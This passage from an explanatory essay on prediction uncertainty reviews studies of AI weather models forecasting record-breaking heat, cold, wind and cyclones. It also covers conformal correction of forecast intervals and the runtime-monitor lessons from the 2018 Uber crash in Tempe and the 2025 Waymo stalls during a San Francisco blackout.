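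The difference on volatile days is about eight breaches against three, so it could be partly due to chance. Schmitt found the same pattern across 16 portfolios without adjusting the settings, with averages of 1.6% and 0.8%, although those portfolios also share one market history. With GARCH forecasts, which already respond to volatility, every method kept breaches on volatile days below 1%, so the extra weighting was unnecessary. An interval method can partly compensate for a forecast that adapts slowly, but this compensation may not be needed when the forecast itself responds to changing conditions.

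Other researchers have applied the adaptive approach to other markets. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists work by Fantazzini in 2024 on a large set of crypto-assets and a 2025 method by Aich and colleagues for financial time series. It describes a general move towards methods that account for the current state of the market.

### The day of a break

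Without further assumptions, the adaptive guarantee applies only to long-run averages, not to any single day. Gibbs and Candès show that the miss rate will be close to the target at most times if the data change slowly, but a sudden break does not meet that condition.

Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve and triple in size overnight. The share of outcomes inside a 90% interval drops to about 42%. If γ is 0.005, the working miss rate then falls by roughly a quarter of a percentage point per day. After ten days it has fallen from 10% to about 7.6%, and coverage has risen only to around 45%, ignoring the small effect of adding the new errors to a long record.

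Weighting past errors can help sooner, but only if the break resembles something in the record. Schmitt proves that, if errors are independent once the market conditions are known, coverage falls short of its target by at most twice the weighted average distance between the old error distributions and today's. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If it averages 5 percentage points, a 90% interval still has at least 80% coverage. Nobody can compute this limit on the day of an unprecedented break, because the distance is not yet known.

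A home-buying firm would face a longer delay than a share trader, who learns each day whether yesterday's prediction interval was right. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold about half of their homes within three months and three quarters within six. A firm buying at Zillow's pace would have bought nearly ten thousand more homes in the three months it took to resell half of the first ones, and it could have widened its intervals only as those resales came in. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

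## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they have decades of detailed data on past weather. AI models trained on those data now often match or beat the leading physics-based forecasts in average accuracy. Record-breaking weather is a harder test for these models because their training data contain nothing as hot, cold or windy for that place and time of year.

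### How a learned weather model differs from a physics-based one

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of atmospheric motion to calculate how it will change. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A learned model replaces most or all of the equations with a neural network. The network predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the input for the next one. Most of these networks were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a physics-based model.

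This difference makes new records a good test of prediction beyond the training data. The equations work the same way on either side of a record, but a network learns only from past examples. The shift is also easy to measure, as the number of degrees by which the temperature passes the old record.

The test isn't perfect, because a local record may resemble weather that a global model has seen elsewhere, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*. A temperature of 40°C might be a record in London but ordinary for a summer day in Baghdad. The atmosphere can also be in a state unfamiliar to the model without breaking any record.

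### Single forecasts of records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with three learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test years counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat records, because it covers many cells and may last for days, so there were far fewer independent events.

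Across all days, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. All but Pangu-Weather also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time. The gap was largest in short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

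The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it only slightly underestimated large heat and wind records.

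The learned models also predicted too few records. They tended to make errors on the same events, so combining them would help less than combining models with unrelated errors. GraphCast did worse than HRES in 2020 even though the version tested was trained on data up to 2019, which may already have included values as extreme as some of the "records".

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken favours exaggerated forecasts over honest ones. A forecaster who predicted extreme heat every day would do well on such a test, because it leaves out all the false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

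Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They reported errors on all days, which gave no sign that any model was exaggerating extremes. They also adjusted the forecasts so that HRES and a learned model caught the same share of records, and found that a smaller share of HRES's alarms were false. Finally, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors, though on a much smaller set of cases.

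These checks deal with models that predict too many extremes. But selecting days by their outcome also makes an unbiased forecast seem to underestimate extremes. GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The ideal single forecast is 38°C, which has no bias over all such days. The table shows how the bias changes when we keep only the hottest days.

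| Days included | Average actual temperature | Average error of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C (any record) | 41.1°C | −3.1°C |
| Above 41°C | 41.9°C | −3.9°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | −4.7°C |
| Above 43°C | 43.6°C | −5.6°C |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, just as it did for the learned models, although this forecast is ideal and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues use this to show that growing errors alone are not evidence that a model can't extrapolate. But it doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same days.

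### Training without strong cyclones

A more direct way to test whether a model depends on past examples is to remove some and retrain it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and others did this in a 2025 PNAS paper, which Zhang and colleagues cite. They trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet with and without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones in the data, then tested them on Category 5 storms. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without the stronger cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

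When the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill in that basin, so it had apparently learned from storms elsewhere. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 may have a similar explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can forecast a new event if the event resembles past extremes in other regions.

Each of these models issues a single forecast with no stated uncertainty. The experiments show that the forecasts were often wrong about extremes, but they don't show whether a learned model could have indicated that an extreme was possible.

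### How probabilistic models produce a range of forecasts

A probabilistic weather model produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures for the same period, called members. One weather model can produce any number of members, whereas the members of an image ensemble are separately trained networks. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, runs 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions.

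GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a *diffusion model*. For each 12-hour step, it starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a weather map that is plausible given the preceding weather. Starting from different noise produces a different ensemble member. AIFS ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble, also relies on random variation, but it is trained directly to produce a set of forecasts that represents the uncertainty well. WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model also known as FGN, is trained similarly. It combines four separately trained networks and adds learned random variations within each.

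The score that AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2 learn from is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − half the average distance between members

Suppose three members forecast 39°C, 41°C and 43°C, and the temperature reaches 43°C. Their average distance from the outcome is (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2. The average distance between two members picked at random, allowing the same one twice, is 16/9, or about 1.78. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 0.89 = 1.11. A single forecast of 41°C would score 2, and lower is better. If the temperature reached 41°C, the ensemble would score 0.44 and the single forecast a perfect 0, so spread helps only when there is real uncertainty. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, and it equals the Brier score for exceeding a threshold, added up over all thresholds.

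A good CRPS can still hide a badly judged spread, so researchers also compare the spread with the error:

spread-skill ratio = √(average variance of the members / average squared error of their mean)

The ratio should be about 1. If members typically differ from their mean by 2°C but the mean is typically wrong by 4°C, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. Because the ratio is an average, it can be close to 1 even when the ensemble has too much spread on calm days and too little before a heatwave.

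Researchers can also make an ensemble from a model designed to give one forecast, by running it repeatedly from altered starting conditions. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) did this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, SFNO, in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They made 50-member ensembles with four kinds of perturbation. Two were smooth random noise, scaled to how much each variable normally varies. The other two were based on *bred vectors*, which researchers find by running the model from a slightly altered start and seeing which differences grow fastest.

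The simple noise worked about as well as the bred vectors, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation. The models captured temperature extremes better than rainfall extremes. Their ensembles narrowed but did not close the gap with IFS ENS and AIFS ENS, probably because changing the starting conditions doesn't change what a model learned. A model that smooths out extremes will tend to do so in all 50 runs.

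### Learned ensembles on heat records

In October 2026, two studies tested models designed to produce ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with IFS ENS on land temperatures in 2022. It again defined records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, but scored the forecasts on all days, so false alarms counted against a model.

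The learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, gave better forecasts than IFS ENS. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than IFS ENS's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Both scored better than IFS ENS at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. On days when a record was broken, the average of their members was typically wrong by 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for IFS ENS.

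The learned ensembles' stated uncertainty was also more reliable than that of IFS ENS, which had a spread-skill ratio of only 0.65 to 0.70 at short lead times. Heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as IFS ENS predicted, and 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as the learned ensembles predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of IFS ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than any of the 50 IFS ENS members predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

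Part of this advantage disappears if forecasters correct the physics-based ensemble's systematic errors, as weather services normally do. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction, which replaces the ensemble with a bell curve fitted to past forecasts at each location. Only 9% to 16% of records were then hotter than every ensemble member. But records occurred only 0.72 times as often as the corrected forecasts predicted, and the Brier score of these forecasts was just 14% better than that of the original ensemble. A test that counted only missed records would have scored this overprediction as an improvement.

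### Cold, wind and larger margins

The other October study, by Van Velthoven and colleagues, covered cold and wind as well as heat. It compared four learned ensembles with IFS ENS for 2022, on a coarser grid and with records based on 1979 to 2021. The researchers scored all days with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. For heat, they raised every value below the record to the record before computing the score.

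With a record of 40°C, the members 39, 41 and 43 from the example become 40, 41 and 43. An observed temperature of 38°C also becomes 40, and the ensemble scores 0.67 because two of its members predicted a record that did not happen. An ensemble whose members all stayed below the record would score 0.

Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than IFS ENS on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. At ten days, they scored only 2% to 10% better on heat and 9% to 17% better on cold. On wind records, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better than IFS ENS at two days, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Two of the three better models scored slightly worse than IFS ENS at ten days on wind records that exceeded the old limit by two standard deviations of the month's usual extremes.

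For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over IFS ENS grew with the margin above the record. At two standard deviations beyond it, their two-day forecasts scored 55% to 62% better. This is limited evidence that they can extrapolate, because only 28 observations in the test year were that hot, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement also came from cases without such heat, in which the learned ensembles raised fewer false alarms. IFS ENS predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 observations that were that hot, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than IFS ENS's.

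The result for cold was more convincing. On actual cold records with the same margin, WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38°C and IFS ENS 0.74°C.

Models with better scores could still give inaccurate probabilities. At the same large margin for heat, two of the learned models predicted records more than twice as often as they occurred, and the other two predicted them only about two thirds as often as they occurred.

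### Why the studies disagree

The choice of reference data can by itself reverse the result, even though the disagreement looks like one between single forecasts and ensembles. To map what the weather actually was, researchers commonly use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts each forecast. The operational analysis has a grid spacing of about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5, so it shows more detail in mountains and along coasts.

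ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The table shows which kind of model did better when each dataset was used as the reference.

| Forecasts compared | Test year | Reference data | Better on heat records | Better on wind records |
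|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, original test | 2018 and 2020 | ERA5 for learned models, operational analysis for HRES | Physics-based | Physics-based |
| Single forecasts, re-test | 2020 | ERA5 | Learned | Physics-based |
| Single forecasts, re-test | 2020 | Operational analysis | Physics-based | Physics-based |
| WeatherNext 2 and GenCast ensembles | 2022 | Operational analysis | Learned | Not tested |
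| WeatherNext 2 and GenCast ensembles | 2022 | ERA5 | Mixed | Not tested |
| Four learned ensembles | 2022 | ERA5 | Learned | Mixed |
| Four learned ensembles | 2022 | Operational analysis | Mixed, but mostly learned at larger margins | Mixed |

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-tested single forecasts from the same models as the original study, on a coarser grid. Changing only the reference reversed the ranking on temperature records two days ahead. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking each model against the data it was built around. They also compared the models against a common reference, the operational analysis, but that reference favoured HRES in the re-test. Their conclusion about wind is better supported, since HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference. However, in cases where both models had forecast a wind record, the learned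 models did better when ERA5 was the reference.

Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with data from 5,778 weather stations, a check that depends less on either map. The two learned ensembles still had better Brier scores for heat records, by 7% to 19% depending on the model and lead time. Both maps use station data, so the check isn't fully independent, but it supports the claim that the learned ensembles were better at forecasting heat.

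The type of forecast matters too. Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES did well in the original study because it is a single simulation, which keeps the peaks that an average smooths out. On record days in 2022, HRES forecast warmer temperatures than the IFS ENS average more than 80% of the time. Being a single simulation can't fully explain this, because a random member of the ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, even on record days. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble, and the researchers checked it against its own starting conditions, so it may have had a real advantage, been checked against data that favoured it, or both.

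The scores also measure different things. For heat records two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 21% better than IFS ENS on the score that covers all days, but 3% worse on record days alone. The test year seems less important, because the original study found the same pattern in two very different years and the re-test reversed the temperature result within one of them. Still, both October studies rely mainly on 2022, and neither changes the model type, reference and score one at a time for the same set of models.

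The evidence for 2022 indicates that learned models can sometimes forecast heat beyond past records, but it doesn't show that they can do so however extreme the heat. Whether they can forecast wind beyond past records remains an open question.

### Tropical cyclones

A cyclone forecast can be right about where the storm will go but wrong about its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested location and strength forecasts separately on 178 cyclones. To judge the location forecasts, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability density at the storm's actual position.

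For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than IFS ENS did. An operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. For 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, the earlier GenCast gave a higher density than IFS ENS in 68% of cases, and FourCastNet 3, another learned ensemble, did so in 58%.

The learned ensembles were better at forecasting a storm's position, but their forecasts of wind strength, and the uncertainty they gave for those forecasts, were unreliable. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned ensembles also had too little spread at intermediate lead times, with the reference wind too often above or below every member, whereas IFS ENS had too much spread.

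The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the learned models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis. However, the models reproduced the physical link between stronger winds and lower pressure quite well. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

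The test included only cyclones that actually formed, so it did not assess forecasts of storms that never appeared. Chalumeau and colleagues also note that in another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles tested. TCBench used different models, seasons and scoring, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Correcting the intervals

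Adaptive conformal prediction can correct an ensemble's spread without changing the model. It widens prediction intervals after an outcome falls outside them and narrows them after one falls inside. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied it to temperature and rainfall forecasts from 2022 to 2024 by GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts.

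For a 90% interval, they took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble and adjusted both ends by the same amount, with a separate adjustment for each place, variable and lead time. The original intervals were usually too narrow. After the correction, average coverage was almost exactly 90%, and it took only days to come within one percentage point of that target. The CRPS hardly changed, so the method did not reach its target by making the intervals needlessly wide.

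A five-day forecast can't contribute to the adjustment until its outcome is known five days later. Gibbs and Candès had left such delays as an open problem. Asch and colleagues prove that the long-run guarantee survives a fixed delay. After T forecasts, the miss rate differs from its target by at most

(b + τη) / (ηT)

where b is the width of the range of possible values, τ is the delay and η is the step size. The delay therefore contributes at most τ/T. With a delay of 5 days and 1,000 daily forecasts, this is half a percentage point.

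The guarantee covers only the average over all forecasts, so it may not hold for extremes. Asch and colleagues counted a day as extreme if the actual value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Every original ensemble had lower coverage on these days than overall. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures, but improved coverage of extreme rainfall only marginally. The researchers suggest adjusting the upper and lower ends of each forecast range separately, which would probably help because extreme heat and rain affect only the upper end.

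However, a forecast can be good even if its intervals have low coverage on extreme days. In the earlier example, where the possible temperatures are centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the ideal 90% interval runs from 34.7°C to 41.3°C. It covers only about 68% of the days that turn out hotter than the 40°C record. Raising that to 90% would mean widening the interval on every day with this forecast, including those that stay below the record, because nobody can tell in advance which days will break it. Grouping days by their forecast is a fairer test. The ideal forecast gives each of these days a 16% chance of breaking the record, so about 16% of them should break it.

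## Self-driving cars that met situations they could not resolve

A self-driving car has to act on its predictions within seconds, so an estimate of uncertainty is useful only if it changes how the car drives. Engineers do this with a *runtime monitor*, which checks the rest of the system while the car is in use. A monitor needs a signal of uncertainty or novelty, a threshold at which the signal counts as an alarm, and a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or requesting help from a person. A test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian in 2018 after repeatedly changing its classification of her without slowing down. In San Francisco in 2025, so many driverless taxis requested help at once that the staff could not keep up.

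### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

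The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the positions recorded before the change. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

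A self-driving car needs an object's earlier positions to predict where it will go, because a single position doesn't show movement. If an object is 20 feet to the left of the car's lane and was 25 feet to the left a second ago, it will reach the lane in about four seconds at that speed.

The table shows how the system classified the woman. The last column is a rough estimate, based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, of the steady braking needed to stop the car before it reached her. It is given as a fraction of the acceleration due to gravity (g) and ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

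| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 0.2 g |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 0.2 g |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 0.3 g |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 0.3 g |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 0.3 to 0.4 g |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 0.4 g |
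| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 0.4 g |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 0.7 g |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 0.9 g |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the system predicted for the woman crossed the car's path. The system then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her crossing only after consistently tracking her as a pedestrian.

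The system changed its label for the woman more than five times. These changes were a sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement between the members of an ensemble, but the system wasn't designed to slow the car in response. A monitor that counted the changes could have started braking at the second one, 4.2 seconds before impact, when about 0.3 g would have been enough. We can't tell from one crash how well such a monitor would work in general. If labels also changed often for harmless objects, the car would have kept slowing down unnecessarily.

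### The delay before braking

The system did not brake hard even after it predicted a collision. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system treated the situation as an emergency and held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay, called *action suppression*, because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

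The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 60 feet during the delay, which ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard if doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

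Removing the delay alone would not have been enough. With braking force building at 5 m/s³, braking for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the speed from 43 mph to only about 35 mph. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have fallen to about 27 mph. Slowing earlier, while the system was still changing its classification, would have helped far more.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 5 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people fail to monitor an automated system adequately. Research it cites found that people are worse at noticing failures when a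 system rarely fails, so a human backup can become less reliable as the technology improves. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed recordings of the remaining one.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as another fallback, but Uber had disabled it, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

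Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Its own system now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, an updated version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But its cars were now limited to 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so that result may not hold at the original speed.

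### How false alarms limit the threshold

A monitor makes so many checks that even a low rate of false alarms can make a car undriveable. Suppose it checks the camera picture 10 times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. At the usual benchmark threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it would raise 1,800 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. To raise only one every ten hours, it could wrongly flag no more than one familiar picture in 360,000, and a threshold that flags so few would also miss more unfamiliar pictures.

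The monitor could instead wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about 4.5 times an hour. But successive pictures from the same camera are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. A car at 45 mph also travels 66 feet every second while the monitor waits.

Needless hard braking is dangerous because it adds to the risk of a rear-end collision. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to false alarms.

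One solution is to use a low threshold for a mild response and a high one for a drastic response. Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 10,000, slowing down slightly as 1 and braking hard as 100. By the same reasoning as the abstention rule, slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000, and braking hard is worthwhile if it reduces it by more than 1 in 100. A car with these two thresholds could slow gently when it cannot settle on a classification, and brake hard only when it predicts a collision.

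The signal can come from inside or outside the model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call a built-in detector a *filter* and a separate one a *wrapper*. A filter is more efficient, but its performance depends on the model it is meant to check, while a wrapper gives an independent check but needs a second algorithm. They also say that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which did well on corrupted pictures, can help with testing beforehand but are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses while a system is running.

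An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. The review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its network highly uncertain, although the colour doesn't affect where the robot can safely go. An ideal detector would respond only to unfamiliar features that matter for the task, which requires some understanding of the task as well as the data.

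### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, so other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car may also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sudden increase in requests created a backlog. Waymo said in a filing with the state regulator that its cars wait until staff deal with their requests, and that 829 of them operated in the affected area between noon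 and 11 p.m.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' report on a March 2026 city hearing, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026), or about 36 for each staff member. At the hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News.

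The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of this to the regulator. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said the cars had disrupted access to the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). The city's emergency director testified that police had to help move cars at at least four intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that one of her staff phoned Waymo and spent nearly an hour on hold.

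Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Both may have contributed, but a backlog means many cars could still send requests. In Hürriyet Daily News' *San Francisco power outage exposes limits of self-driving*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Waymo suspended it that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

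### How a queue of uncertain cars builds up

An example with invented numbers shows how a help service with plenty of spare capacity can still fail. Suppose 600 cars share 20 remote staff, and each request takes one minute, so the staff can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per hour of driving, so the fleet sends 10 a minute. The cars run into difficulty for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. If requests arrive at random, they will exceed 20 in only about one minute out of 600.

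Then the traffic lights go out, and each car sends a request for every 10 minutes of driving. With all 600 cars moving, this makes 60 requests a minute, three times as many as the staff can handle. After ten minutes, about 250 cars have stopped to wait. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, with 400 cars stopped and the other 200 sending 20 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. Each stopped car then waits about 19 minutes for a free member of staff.

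The table compares some possible responses, once the queue has settled.

| Situation | Cars in service | Cars stopped | Wait for a free member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 600 | About 10 | Almost none |
| Power cut, no changes | 600 | 400 | 19 minutes |
| Power cut, twice as many staff | 600 | 200 | 4 minutes |
| Power cut, half the cars withdrawn | 300 | 100 | 4 minutes |
| Power cut, cars ask a quarter as often | 600 | About 15 | Almost none |

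Doubling the staff helps, but the company would have to pay for people who have little to do on ordinary days. Withdrawing cars helps only if the company does it before they get stuck. The most effective change in this example is to reduce the number of requests, which is possible because they are all much the same. Once someone confirms that the lights are out across a district, the company can send that information to every car there.

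Waymo chose this approach, updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. The risk is that fewer people now check the cars' decisions. If the software handles a certain kind of dark intersection wrongly, every car in the fleet may repeat the mistake.

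The abstention rule also needs adjusting for a fleet, because its simplest form uses a fixed penalty for asking for help. In the example, a request delays a car by one minute on an ordinary day and by about 20 minutes during the power cut. A threshold that suits one uncertain car can be far too cautious when hundreds are uncertain for the same reason.

A large crowd caused similar trouble on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. The congestion that made the first fallback fail also trapped the tow trucks, which were the second, so some removals took three to four hours. Information about power cuts would not have helped here.

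### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Whether a fallback is safe depends on where the car is and what is happening around it. Slowing down would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. Stopping at a dark intersection may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous if a fire engine is behind it or dozens of other cars do the same. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over is often better, if there is room and the car can do it without waiting for permission.

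Waymo's cars have also driven on when they should have stopped, so making them stop less readily everywhere would not solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas the month before because cars were entering flooded streets. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure.

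CBS News doesn't say whether the cars' software registered anything unusual in these cases. If it did, the threshold or the fallback was at fault, as in Tempe. Otherwise, the cars needed a better signal, because changing the threshold would not have helped.

### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its claims apply only within the *operational design domain*, the conditions that the developers designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues explain that a detector for unfamiliar inputs can help show when a car has left this domain, as when a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese road sign. The detector can also reveal gaps in the training data within the domain. For example, a rare European sign may have appeared in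 too few training pictures for the car to learn it.

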